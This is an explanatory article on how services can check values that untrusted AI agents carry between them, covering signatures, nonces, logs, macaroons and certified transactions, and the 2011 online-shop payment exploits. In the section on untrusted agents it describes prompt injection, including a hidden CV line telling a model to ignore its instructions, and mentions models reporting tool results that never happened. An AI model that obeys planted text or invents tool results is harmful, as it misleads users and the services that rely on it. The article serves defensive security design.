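# Untrusted AI agents and attested values: how services check what an agent tells them

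## Why a service cannot take an agent's word for a value

An AI agent is a program, driven by a language model, that carries out a user's task by calling tools and online services. A user might ask an agent to find running shoes for under $100, put a pair in a shop's cart and pay for them from a bank account. The shop and the bank are services. Each holds its own data and answers calls, and the agent controls neither. The two usually don't communicate directly. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, each service connects to the agent rather than to other services, so any information the bank needs from the shop must pass through the agent.

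Suppose an agent is paying for a shopping cart that comes to $80. The shop computed that total, but the bank gets it from the agent, which read the number from one service and put it into a call to the other. An attacker may have hijacked the agent, the model may have made a mistake, or the agent's owner may be a thief, and the bank sees the same kind of call in every case. The general remedy is for the party that computes a value to vouch for it in a form others can check, so that the agent only carries the value.

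### Permission to pay and the amount to pay

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split a call to a service into an operator and operands. The operator is the action, such as "transfer", and the operands are its values, such as "$100" and "Bob". Together they make up the operation, "transfer $100 to Bob".

Websites commonly control access according to who the operator is, usually through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The user approves a request, an authorization server issues the program an access token (a string of characters), and the program presents the token with each call. The token has a scope, a list of permissions such as "read balance" or "make transfers". It is typically a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as one that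 anybody holding it can use without proving possession of a secret key.

To pay the shop $80, the agent calls "transfer" with that amount and the shop's account number, and attaches its token. The bank checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and good for transfers, then sends the money. It would also send $800, or pay a different account, if the agent asked, because the token's scope doesn't specify an amount or a recipient. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls of this sort, in which they kept the operator but changed the operands, and scope-based permission allowed all of them.

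An obvious fix is to put the amount into the permission. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), an extension of the standard, notes that a scope cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, and adds a field for the currency, the amount and the creditor's account. The user consents to those details and the bank enforces them. This is an improvement when everyone knows the amount beforehand. But the program that wants access fills in the field, so if the agent writes $95 when the shop computed $80, the bank will enforce $95 unless the user notices.

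Users can't be relied on to notice wrong values call after call. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who face a stream of low-level confirmations switch on automatic approval. A spending cap isn't enough either, because a limit of $500 per payment still lets an agent pay $499 when the user said to pay $100.

### Copying, computing and inventing

An agent can copy a value from a service, compute it from other values, or make it up. Sharma and colleagues use the running example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. If Citi returns a balance of $1,200, an agent that passes that number along is copying it, and an agent that divides it by four and sends $300 is computing. An agent that never calls Citi but sends $300 because the number looks plausible is making it up. Chase receives the same digits whether the agent computed or guessed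 them, and the guess may even be correct.

A copied value has a source that can vouch for it, as Citi can for the balance it computed and can sign. Only the agent has stated the $300, but Chase can redo the division if it has a balance it can check and knows that the user asked for a quarter. Chase has nothing to check an invented value against. Sometimes this is harmless because the user wanted the agent to invent the value. For example, an agent has to make up a polite payment reference, and picking the "nicest" of five hotels takes a judgement that no bank can recompute.

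So generating a value and attesting it are separate acts. To generate a value is to produce it. To attest a value is to state it in a form, usually signed, that others can check and the agent cannot forge. The party entitled to do this is the authoritative service, the one that computes or holds the value: a bank for its customers' balances, a shop for its carts. Whatever the agent alone reports remains a claim. (The word "attestation" has narrower official meanings as well. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, list one about signed measurements stored in hardware and another about statements that a thing meets its requirements, and they advise writers to qualify the term.)

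The same ranking appears in research on provenance, the record of where a value came from and what produced it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort these records by origin. Some come from the runtime, the ordinary software that sends the model's calls and returns the results. Others are inferred afterwards by a person or another model. They consider records that the agent itself declares, such as a citation it wrote, the weakest, because the cited source may not support the statement.

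### The cryptographic tools

Attestation needs a way to fix a value so that the courier cannot change it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing the $80 to $81 produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. A hash alone doesn't stop a dishonest courier, who can alter the price and compute a new hash to match.

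A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a secret key shared by two parties. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. An agent without the key cannot produce a valid tag for $81. But because both parties hold the key, the tag doesn't prove to an outsider which of them made it. Ten services would also need 45 keys for each pair to have its own.

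A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key, which is the only one that can make the signature, and publishes the public key, which is enough to check it. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a third party can verify that the data is intact and came from whoever holds the private key. A shop can therefore sign a cart total once, and any bank with the shop's public key can check it, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

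If the shop signed "$80" for a cart yesterday, that signature still verifies today, even though the price has changed. Presenting a genuine message again is called a replay. The standard defence is a nonce, a value created for a single use. The bank can send a random number and require it in the signed reply, or it can remember the nonces it has already accepted and refuse repeats. Jones and Hardt also warn of redirection, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one server to another that wrongly accepts it as its own. A nonce doesn't prevent this if the second server has never seen it, so a well-designed message also names its intended recipient.

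The remaining tool is the append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but lets nobody alter or remove old ones undetected. It is usually built as a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating this until a single root hash remains, and signs that root together with the number of entries. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, and the checker recomputes the root. For n entries the path has about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "receipt" for a signed proof that the log contains a statement.

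Few agent systems yet protect their records with signing, tamper evidence or attestation. Wang and colleagues found no mention of these protections in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they tabulated. Anyone who relies on a plain log has to trust the party that keeps it.

### What a signature proves

None of these tools bears on whether $80 is the right price. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out in 1990 what else a receiver has to assume. Their logic gets from a signed message to a belief in its content by three rules, given here for a receiver P, a sender Q and a statement X:

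1. If P believes that a public key belongs to Q, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P believes that Q once said X.
2. If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, then P believes that Q believes X now.
3. If P also believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, meaning that Q is an authority on the matter, then P believes X.

When a shop signs a cart total of $80 together with the bank's nonce, the bank can draw three conclusions in turn: the shop stated $80, the shop stands by that figure now, and the total is $80, because a shop is the authority on its own carts. If an agent signs the same statement with its own key, the bank can still conclude that the agent stated $80 and, assuming the agent is sincere, that it stands by that figure now. But the bank can't conclude that the total is $80, because an agent has no authority over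 a shop's prices.

The logic takes jurisdiction as a premise and isn't designed to handle dishonest senders, so it can show what the bank is relying on but not whether that reliance is wise. A later standard, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), which defines a format for signed digital credentials, warns that a credential can be verifiable even if its claims are false. Birkholz and colleagues similarly acknowledge that logs make a dishonest issuer accountable afterwards but don't prevent the dishonesty.

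In *PCM*, a protocol for messages between agents, Ghosh (2026) describes one agent asking another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent adds that a person named Alice approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. Encrypting the connection and signing the message both establish which agent sent the request, but they don't show that its claims are true, because a lying agent can sign false claims.

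A service also cannot trust a value just because the agent says it is quoting someone. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) has a separate operator for quotation, and points out that if A quotes B as saying something, B need not have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying. If an agent tells a bank "The shop says $80", the bank has only the agent's word that the shop said so. The paper also explains that a receiver can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and lose no confidence that the signer sent it. The agent can therefore carry the shop's own signed statement to the bank without weakening the evidence that it came from the shop.

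### What "untrusted" means

A service that treats an agent as untrusted is assuming the worst case, without accusing the agent of anything. Ghosh defines a single adversary with full control of the sending agent, which covers a hijacked model, a model that reports things that never happened, malicious code in the agent's process, and another process that has obtained the agent's credentials. Sharma and colleagues add that the services should judge whether an agent is trusted. Many people reportedly buy a separate Mac Mini to run OpenClaw, an agent they host themselves, presumably because they think such a machine is trustworthy. But a bank dealing with the agent can't see the machine and has no reason to rely on its owner's opinion of it.

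An agent can be hijacked, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read and the agent then acts on it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. A product page could carry a similar line telling an agent where to send the payment.

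The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between its owner's instructions and a stranger's text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and recommends non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

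An agent can report a wrong value without being attacked. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, and experiments in 2026 measured how often. It makes sense to treat errors and attacks alike, because the bank cannot tell whether a figure of $800 came from a hijacked agent or from one that misplaced a decimal point, and a check strong enough to catch the first will catch the second. The drawback is that honest agents must supply the same evidence as dishonest ones. Even with such checks, as Ghosh says of his own protocol, a compromised agent can still ask for anything its permissions allow.

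### The trusted computing base

If the agent is untrusted, the service has to trust something else. Lampson and colleagues describe the trusted computing base as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. Here, "trusted" means that a part's failure would break the guarantee, not that the part is reliable.

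The untrusted parts can still do milder damage. Lampson and colleagues ask for a system that is "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted component fails, the system may wrongly refuse a request but won't wrongly allow one. An agent that loses or garbles the shop's signed total prevents the user from buying shoes, but it should not be able to make the bank pay the wrong amount.

Moving the agent out of the base leaves a good deal inside. Sharma and colleagues, whose own design wraps values in signed "envelopes" that record how each one arose, list five things it depends on:

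- an authentic user interface
- encrypted connections between the parties
- a language model at each service that correctly translates the user's task into code
- services that are truthful about the data for which they are the authority
- a user who reads every task carefully before submitting it

The last of these is a demanding requirement. The central part of Ghosh's protocol is a signing service that holds all the keys and writes the log, and the agent must have no way to control it.

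To accept the $80 cart, the bank has to trust that its checking code is correct, that it has the shop's real public key, that the shop has kept its private key secret, and that the shop is telling the truth about the cart. If a shop advertises shoes at $60 but signs a total of $80, every check on the agent will still pass. Sharma and colleagues class a price that changes mid-purchase as a business dispute that can arise with or without an agent, and they leave the services to resolve it.

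## Online shops that trusted values carried by the browser, 1987 to 2011

The problem is older than AI agents. When a customer pays an online shop through a company such as PayPal, the shop and PayPal have to agree on what the customer owes and has paid, and many of their messages travel through the customer's browser. The customer controls the browser and can make it send anything. In 2011 researchers described how they had exploited this to get goods from real shops for less than the price, or for free. Two ideas from the 1980s help explain why this worked.

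In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial computer security. Military systems mainly controlled who could read secrets. They argued that businesses care more about fraud and error, and so need to control how data changes. In their model, users can change important data only through a certified procedure, a program that someone has checked to make sure it always takes the data from one valid state to another. The procedure may read unchecked input, such as what a user types, but it must turn any such input into valid data or reject it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a workshop held in response to their paper in October 1987. In Clark and Wilson's terms, anything a browser sends is unchecked input, so a shop's procedure for marking an order as paid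 has to give the right result for every value the browser might send.

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

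Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and wouldn't have one for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. An AI agent that uses its owner's bank access to pay whoever a web page names is in much the same position as the compiler. But a capability only controls which file a program can write to, not whether the contents are right, and most of the errors in the shops of 2011 concerned the contents.

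### A shop, a cashier and a dishonest shopper

In *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), Wang, Chen and colleagues studied shops that took payments through PayPal, Amazon Payments and Google Checkout, which they called "cashiers". They read the source code of NopCommerce and Interspire, two popular programs for running an online shop, and tested the large retailers Buy.com and JR.com without seeing their code. They found nine flawed checkout systems.

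In the talk that accompanied the paper, Wang and colleagues compare the situation to a child with two parents. The child asks his mother for one thing, and she tells him to have his father call her. He then tells his father that she has agreed to something slightly different. The father calls and the parents agree, but they are talking about different requests. Direct contact between the two honest parties doesn't help if both rely on the child to tell them what the conversation is about.

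The attacker in the study is a shopper who can send requests to any public web address where the shop or the cashier accepts them, in any order and with any values, such as an order number. He doesn't break into any server or intercept anyone else's traffic, and all the connections are encrypted. But he can send requests to an address that the shop meant for the cashier, or open a seller account and act as a shop himself. The researchers opened such accounts under false names, using $25 gift cards bought with cash.

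To find out which values this attacker could influence, they labelled every argument in every message by three rules:

1. A newly generated value gets the label of the party that generated it: T for the target shop, C for the cashier, A for the attacker.
2. A signed value gets the label of its signer, marked with an asterisk, and keeps that label whoever passes it on.
3. An unsigned value that the attacker sends gets the label A, wherever it originally came from.

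Under the third rule, if a shop calculates a total of $80 and sends it to the cashier through the shopper's browser without a signature, the $80 counts as the attacker's number when it arrives, even if nobody has changed it. The rule also suits a value that an AI agent carries from one service to another.

### Paying $1.76 for a $17.76 order

The simplest flaw was in the way NopCommerce handled PayPal Standard, PayPal's most basic payment method. An honest purchase went as follows:

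1. The shopper's browser asks the shop to place an order. The shop stores the order number and the total in its database and marks the order "pending".
2. The shop redirects the browser to PayPal, putting the order number and total in the web address. It doesn't sign them.
3. The browser calls PayPal with those values, and the shopper pays the total that they specify.
4. PayPal records the payment and redirects the browser back to the shop with a transaction number.
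5. The browser gives the shop the transaction number.
6. The shop contacts PayPal directly, identifies itself and asks for the details of that transaction. PayPal returns the order number, the amount paid and some other fields.
7. The shop looks up the order in its database. If the order exists and is still pending, the shop marks it "paid" and sends the shopper a confirmation.

The attacker changes the total in step 3. PayPal has no record of the shop's price, so it charges whatever amount the browser sends. In step 7 the shop's code reads the order number from PayPal's reply but doesn't check the amount.

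To test this, Wang and colleagues installed NopCommerce on their own server, ordered an item priced at $17.76 and paid $1.76. The shop marked the order as paid, and its invoice recorded a payment of $17.76, with no sign that the real payment was smaller.

A value that a shop fetches directly from a trusted party can still be one that the attacker chose. The designers of this checkout took some care not to rely on the browser. In step 6 the shop asks PayPal directly, over a connection the shopper can't tamper with, and PayPal answers truthfully. But PayPal didn't generate the total and is only repeating it. The total is the shop's value (T) in step 2, becomes the attacker's (A) when the browser sends it unsigned in step 3, and is still the attacker's when PayPal reports it in step 6.

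In Burrows, Abadi and Needham's logic, PayPal has jurisdiction over how much a shopper paid, and the shop over how much the shopper owed. The shop in step 7 had both figures, one in PayPal's reply and one in its own database, but did not compare them.

*Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities in E-Commerce Applications* (Sun, Xu and Su, 2014) describes a tool that automatically looks for missing comparisons. The tool starts by marking details such as the order number, the total and the shop's identity as untrusted. Under one of its rules, it removes the mark from a detail when the shop's code compares that detail with a value the shop has reason to trust. The tool found flaws in 12 of the 22 payment modules examined, and 11 of those were new.

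### The conditions for marking an order as paid

What should a shop have established before it marks an order as paid? Wang and colleagues answer with a "payment-completion invariant", a statement that has to remain true whatever anyone does. A shop may change an item's status to "paid" for a shopper's purchase if and only if:

1. the shop owns the item;
2. the cashier guarantees to transfer a payment from the shopper's account to the shop's account;
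3. the payment is for that item, and for only one piece of it;
4. the amount of the payment equals the price of the item.

The NopCommerce flaw violates the last condition. The amount also needs a currency, which the 2011 version leaves out. Sun and colleagues bought a notebook from the Ubuntu online shop for less than its price by switching the payment currency from British pounds to US dollars.

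Each condition links facts held by different parties: the shop's price and the cashier's payment, or the payment and one particular order. Wang and colleagues found that the main pitfall was binding together fields in different messages. They found that protecting single fields from tampering wasn't a big problem, because signatures or direct calls between the servers could do it.

Interspire's handling of PayPal Express, another PayPal method, shows how a binding can fail even when each value is genuine. After charging the shopper, the shop stored a "success" flag in the shopper's session, the server's record of one visit. It then signed the order number and sent the browser to a final page with the signed number. That page checked the signature and the flag before marking the order as paid, but the flag didn't record which order the shopper had paid for.

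The researchers opened two browsers. In the first, they paid for a cheap item and stopped just before the final page. In the second, they ordered an expensive item and skipped the payment. The charge failed, but the shop signed the order number anyway. When they pasted that signed number into the first browser, the shop marked the expensive order as paid. The signature and the payment were both real, but the payment was for the cheap item.

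One payment could also cover many orders. When Interspire used PayPal Standard, PayPal sent a signed notification of each payment to an address supplied by the shopper's browser. The researchers had the notification sent to their own site and left its order number blank. When the order number was missing, Interspire's code took it from a cookie, which is data stored in the browser that the shopper can edit. The researchers could therefore reuse one genuine notification for any number of orders with the same price. At Buy.com, they paid for one order and then reused its PayPal token (a string that identifies a payment) to check out another. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports a similar reuse of one payment proof in x402, a recent system for paying for web requests.

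Interspire built the order from the cart's contents after payment, so a shopper using Google Checkout could add items after Google had fixed the amount to charge. With Amazon Simple Pay, a shopper who had opened a seller account could pay himself and have Amazon send a properly signed confirmation to somebody else's shop.

The researchers got Amazon to sign a made-up price for an item sold by JR.com. Amazon gave sellers a web form that produced a signed checkout button for an item. A hidden field on the form held the seller's ID, and these IDs were public. The researchers entered the item's details and their own price, and put JR.com's ID in the hidden field. Amazon signed the button, and JR.com accepted the payment without checking the amount against its own price. This resembles Hardy's confused deputy, because Amazon had the authority to sign buttons and used it for someone who had no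 right to set JR.com's prices. The signature proved that Amazon had produced the button, not that JR.com had set the price.

This happened partly because nobody had settled who should check what. A shop might assume that every payment notification concerned one of its own sales, while the cashier expected the shop to verify that. Wang and colleagues contrast this with formal payment protocols, which specify what each party must do. Visa and MasterCard had proposed one such protocol, Secure Electronic Transaction. Other researchers had verified parts of it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no real shop used it. Shops used the cashiers' interfaces, which came with a developer's guide and sample code, and whoever wrote the shop's software was responsible for security.

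### Goods from live shops, and the repairs

A flaw in checkout code might not matter much if a shop's accounts staff catch the discrepancy later. To find out whether they do, Wang and colleagues placed at least eight orders with real shops, with advice from a university lawyer. They made sure no shop lost money, for example by cancelling an order, returning the goods or paying the balance afterwards.

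The researchers received a DVD for less than its price from GoodEmotionsDVD.com, which ran NopCommerce. They downloaded two issues of *Linux Journal* from its online shop, which ran Interspire, but paid for only one. They also received an alcohol tester and a charger from Buy.com without paying for either. When they wrote to Buy.com to say they hadn't paid for the $5.99 alcohol tester, customer service replied that its records showed a charge of $5.99.

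Only one shop, LuxePurses.com, noticed a problem. It first promised to send the order, then wrote a few hours later that the payment was $9.74 short. The order number was only 175, and the researchers guess that somebody at this small shop spotted the shortfall by hand. Eight orders are too few to estimate how often shops in general would catch a shortfall, but they show that a large retailer's accounts could record money that never arrived.

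All the companies repaired the flaws. The most widespread flaw was in code that Amazon gave to shops for checking its signatures. Each signed message included the web address of the certificate (a file with the signer's public key) to use for the check. The code fetched that certificate without verifying that it belonged to Amazon, so an attacker could sign a message with his own key and link to his own certificate. Amazon released corrected code 15 days after the report, and announced that it would stop serving requests from the old version 40 days after that.

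NopCommerce's developers fixed the PayPal Standard flaw too. A shop owner later complained on the project's forum, in *PayPal failed payments*, that the software was rejecting genuine payments because PayPal returned a total of 83.55 for an order of 83.52. By then the software was evidently comparing the two totals, and it rejected payments even when they differed by only a few pennies.

A shop can tolerate shoppers altering the payment amount if it compares the payment with the order total. *CVE-2019-14979*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a WordPress payment plugin that let shoppers change the amount they sent to PayPal. The plugin's author agreed that they could, but said the plugin makes this comparison and puts the order on hold if the two amounts differ.

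Other developers still leave the comparison out. In August 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described a WordPress plugin with the same flaw as NopCommerce (*CVE-2026-17016*, 2026). The plugin retrieves the payment details from PayPal but never compares the amount with the order total. It also doesn't check who received the money, so buyers can pay the full price into their own PayPal accounts (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-17012*, 2026). The plugin in NVD's *CVE-2026-9189* confirms that a notification came from PayPal but ignores its amount, currency and recipient. A shopper can make a tiny real payment, name an expensive order in the notification and have the plugin mark that order as paid.

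### Searching for attacks by machine

Finding these flaws by hand took skill, and a search that found no more wouldn't have shown that none remained. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to verify part of Interspire automatically. They translated its code for four payment methods into a simplified model. They couldn't see the cashiers' code, so they wrote a matching model of the cashiers from their public documentation. The two models totaled 506 lines.

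The model represented the attacker as a loop that could call any of ten web interfaces with any arguments on each pass. The attacker stored every signed message it received to replay later, but it couldn't alter messages signed by others. A verification tool called Poirot then searched for a sequence of calls after which the shop had marked an order as paid but the cashier had no correct payment to match it. A correct payment was for the right amount, went to the right shop, and had not been used for an earlier order.

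With a limit of six calls, Poirot found all four of the Interspire flaws that the researchers knew about, in about six minutes each. It also found a version of the PayPal Express attack that they hadn't thought of. They had believed the attack needed two browsers, but this version needed only one, and it worked on the real software.

Proving that no attack existed was much harder. The researchers repaired the flaws in the model and ran the search again. For a single payment method, the search could usually cover every sequence of up to six calls before the computer ran out of memory. With all four methods available, as in the real Interspire, it took 15 minutes to cover four calls and nearly five hours to cover five, and it could not finish six. The researchers suggested that developers keep the payment methods strictly separate so that a tool could check each one separately.

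The model also left out the requirement that the shop own the item, so Poirot couldn't have found an attack like the one on JR.com. Many of the attacks the researchers already knew took five or six calls, so the search could have missed a slightly longer one.

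## Verifying a transaction that spans several companies, 2014 to 2015

A shop can safely release an order only if a record in its own database matches one in the payment company's database, but neither company can see both records. PayPal, for example, won't show a shop its payment database because it includes other shops' transactions. So each company checks the part it can see, and the developers hope that these checks together make the purchase secure.

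Chen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Practical Approach to Protocol-Agnostic Security for Multiparty Online Services*, attributed the resulting failures largely to miscommunication among developers and between developers and protocol designers. Their remedy was to record which code every company ran and to check the whole sequence before the shop released the goods. Around the same time, a group based mostly at Google published the simpler idea of attaching conditions to a permission so that the conditions travel with it.

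### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token, called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions (caveats) but can't remove them. In the paper's running example, a storage service gives a forum website a macaroon for blocks 100 to 500 of its data. The forum narrows it to reading block 235 and passes it to a user, without asking the storage service for a new token.

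This works through a chain of message authentication codes. The service picks a random identifier N and computes a tag from it with a secret key K:

t₀ = MAC(K, N)

The macaroon consists of N and t₀. To add a caveat c₁, the holder uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

t₁ = MAC(t₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on N, c₁ and t₁, but not t₀. The next holder can add a caveat c₂ by computing t₂ = MAC(t₁, c₂). Someone who receives t₂ would need t₁ to remove c₂, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a MAC's key from its output. When the macaroon comes back with a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the final tag with the one it received, and checks the request against each caveat.

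Only the service that issued the macaroon can check it, because checking requires K and anyone else who held K could forge macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limitation for speed. In their measurements, creating a macaroon in Python took 16 microseconds. A public-key version would need an RSA key pair at each handover, and generating one took 54,000 microseconds.

A macaroon can limit a payment as well as a block of data, with a caveat such as "amount at most $100". But a user may want the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from Chase. If they attach the caveat before the agent has called Citi, they have to choose a number without knowing that the right one is $300. Sharma and colleagues object that caveats are concrete constraints fixed when the user delegates the permission, rather than expressions derived from the task.

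Macaroons do offer a partial way around this. A "third-party caveat" requires the holder to fetch a proof from another service, such as a login service's proof that it has authenticated the user as "bob". The proof is itself a macaroon, and the service that issues it can add further caveats. A macaroon for Chase could therefore require a proof from Citi, and Citi could look up the balance and add "amount equals $300". But Citi would have to know that the user wanted a quarter of the balance, and Chase would receive the amount without seeing how Citi calculated it. Birgisson and colleagues also sketch "structural" caveats, which can refer to values in other macaroons sent with the same request, and suggest using them to enforce Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions by requiring proofs in a certain order.

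### One condition over everybody's data

The approach of Chen and colleagues begins with a statement of what a secure purchase is. They published the final version in 2015, in *Securing Multiparty Online Services via Certification of Symbolic Transactions*, and call it Certification of Symbolic Transaction, or CST. The statement is an "ambient predicate", a condition that refers to data held by several parties, so that no single party can evaluate it. For a shop called TStore, the predicate requires that the order being completed is the one the shopper placed, and that the cashier's database contains a payment for which all of the following hold:

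- its status is "Paid";
- its amount equals the price of the order in TStore's database;
- its payee is TStore's seller account;
- its order number is the number of this order.

This is close to the payment-completion invariant of 2011, though it leaves out the requirement that the shop own the item. The condition on the order number stops a shopper from replaying one payment for several orders.

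The predicate isn't specific to any payment method, so Chen and colleagues could use the same one for PayPal Standard and Amazon Simple Pay. A protocol, by contrast, lists local checks for each company without stating the overall goal.

### The shopper who paid himself

Amazon Simple Pay shows how local checks can all pass while the predicate is false. Suppose a shopper orders goods for $35, and TStore gives the order the number 123. An honest purchase goes like this:

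1. TStore records the order as pending. It signs a payment request that contains the order number, the total and a return address at TStore, and sends it to the shopper's browser.
2. The browser passes the request to Amazon. Amazon checks the signature, charges the shopper $35 and records the signer, TStore, as the payee.
3. Amazon signs a confirmation that order 123 is paid, and redirects the browser to the return address with it.
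4. TStore checks that Amazon signed the confirmation, that the status is "Paid" and that order 123 is still pending. It then marks the order complete.

The shopper can't reduce the $35 as he could in the PayPal Standard attack, because that would invalidate TStore's signature. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, describe how he can replace the signature instead. He opens an Amazon seller account under the name Mark, copies TStore's request, removes the signature and signs the request as Mark.

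Amazon now has a correctly signed request from a registered seller, so it charges the shopper $35 and credits the money back to him as the seller, Mark. The return address still points to TStore, so Amazon sends the browser there with its signed confirmation. TStore's usual checks all pass, and it completes order 123.

Every signature in this attack was genuine. Mark signed his own request, and Amazon signed a confirmation of a payment that took place. But the confirmation was for Mark's order 123, and TStore took it to be for its own. TheTStore predicate's conditions on the status, amount and order number were all met, but the condition on the payee was not.

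The only clue in the confirmation was the payee's email address. Amazon had never told shops to check it, and the setup for the shop software NopCommerce had no step for entering the shop's own email address. Amazon later fixed the problem on its side.

### A record of the code each party ran

A single comparison fixes this flaw, but CST is meant to block such attacks even when nobody has noticed that a comparison is missing. TStore can't look up the payee in Amazon's database, so CST instead checks whether the code that the two companies ran guarantees the predicate, whatever the data.

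To answer this, TStore needs to know what code ran. CST adds a field called SymT, for "symbolic transaction", to every message. Each company puts into it a hash of the source code of the function it has just run, wrapped around the record it received. The code in question is only the few functions that carry out the payment protocol, so Chen and colleagues don't think that companies would be giving away much by disclosing it. With function names in place of the hashes, the record of the honest purchase grows as follows:

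- after TStore places the order: `TStore::placeOrder()`
- after Amazon takes the payment: `Amazon::pay(TStore::placeOrder())`
- after TStore's final step: `TStore:completeOrder(Amazon::pay(TStore::placeOrder()))`

A double colon marks output that the company signed, and a single colon marks unsigned output. (Double parentheses, which aren't used for this purchase, mark a direct call from one server to another.) The signature covers the record and the rest of the message, so the shopper can't edit the record. The receiver also checks that the signer is the company named in the record, which stops Mark from putting TStore's name in front of his own step.

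Each company vouches only for its own step. Amazon claims to have run `pay` on a certain input, and TStore claims to have produced that input with `placeOrder`. Shuo Chen, who helped design CST, later worked with Sharma and colleagues on their envelopes, which also bind a signed value to a symbolic record of its origin.

### From the record to a proof

Before it marks the order complete, TStore gives the finished record to a program on its own server called the certifier. The certifier has a list of the companies that TStore trusts for this purpose, which here are TStore itself and Amazon. It works through the following steps:

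1. It reads the record from the outside in, looking for a step by a company that isn't on the list, or an unsigned step whose output travelled through the browser. If it finds one, it discards that step and everything nested inside it. Chen and colleagues compare the record to an onion that may be rotten in the middle.
2. It looks up the source code for each remaining hash in a table, to which anyone can submit code.
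3. It assembles a program that runs these functions in order, each on the output of the one before. The innermost function gets an arbitrary input, and the databases start with arbitrary contents. The program ends by asserting the predicate.
4. It translates the program into a form that an automated verifier, Corral, can analyse. Corral tries to prove that the assertion holds for every possible input.

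Corral finds a proof for the honest purchase. `placeOrder` takes the total from TStore's database, and TStore signs the result. `pay` copies the order number and the total into a payment record and enters the signer as the payee. The payment therefore matches the order for any order number and any price.

In the attack, the record is `TStore:completeOrder(Amazon::pay(MarkStore::placeOrder()))`. MarkStore isn't on the list, so the certifier discards its step, and the assembled program starts with `pay` acting on an arbitrary request, which could come from any seller and be for any amount. TStore refuses to complete the order because Corral can't prove that TStore is the payee. The certifier doesn't detect that Mark received the money. If Mark leaves his step out of the record, the assembled program and the result are the same.

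The verification takes 10 to 30 seconds in most cases, which is too long for a checkout page. But the proof doesn't depend on the order number or the price, so the certifier can store the result and reuse it. If the next customer buys different goods for $80, the purchase produces the same record, and the certifier only has to look it up. Chen and colleagues found that the lookup took too little time to report. If either company changes its code, the hash changes and the certifier runs a new verification. The developers' own test purchases would usually trigger it, so customers wouldn't have to wait.

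Checking one purchase at a time also avoids the memory problem that had stopped the search by Wang and colleagues, which had to cover everything an attacker might do. CST checks only the current purchase and rejects it if it can't be proved secure, so developers only need to make sure that the purchases they intend are provable. However, the rejection comes at the last step, when the shopper may already have paid, so the shop needs a way to reverse the payment. Shops already need this for disputes and failed orders.

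### Tests on deployed software

Chen and colleagues added CST to five commercially deployed systems. Two were NopCommerce's payment modules for Amazon Simple Pay and PayPal Standard. The other three let a user sign in to a website through an outside identity provider, using OpenID, Facebook or Microsoft's Live Connect. For sign-in, the predicate requires that the provider sent its statement about the user to this website rather than another, and that the website logged in the user named in that statement.

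The changes were small. The shops and websites needed between 48 and 119 new or altered lines of code each. OpenID needed another 104 lines that both sides shared and 182 at the provider. The certifier has 347 lines and is the same for every system. Microsoft's *Certification of Symbolic Transaction* (2015), the project's web page, offered working demonstrations in which visitors could turn off the cache and have every purchase fully verified.

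For four of the five systems, however, the researchers couldn't see or change the provider's code. They instead built relay servers, of 100 to 411 lines, that passed messages to the real Amazon, PayPal, Facebook or Microsoft service and attached the record on its behalf. That record contained a hash of code the researchers had written as a "best effort approximation" of the provider's logic. The payments and logins were real, but the proofs were partly about this approximation, not the code the providers were running.

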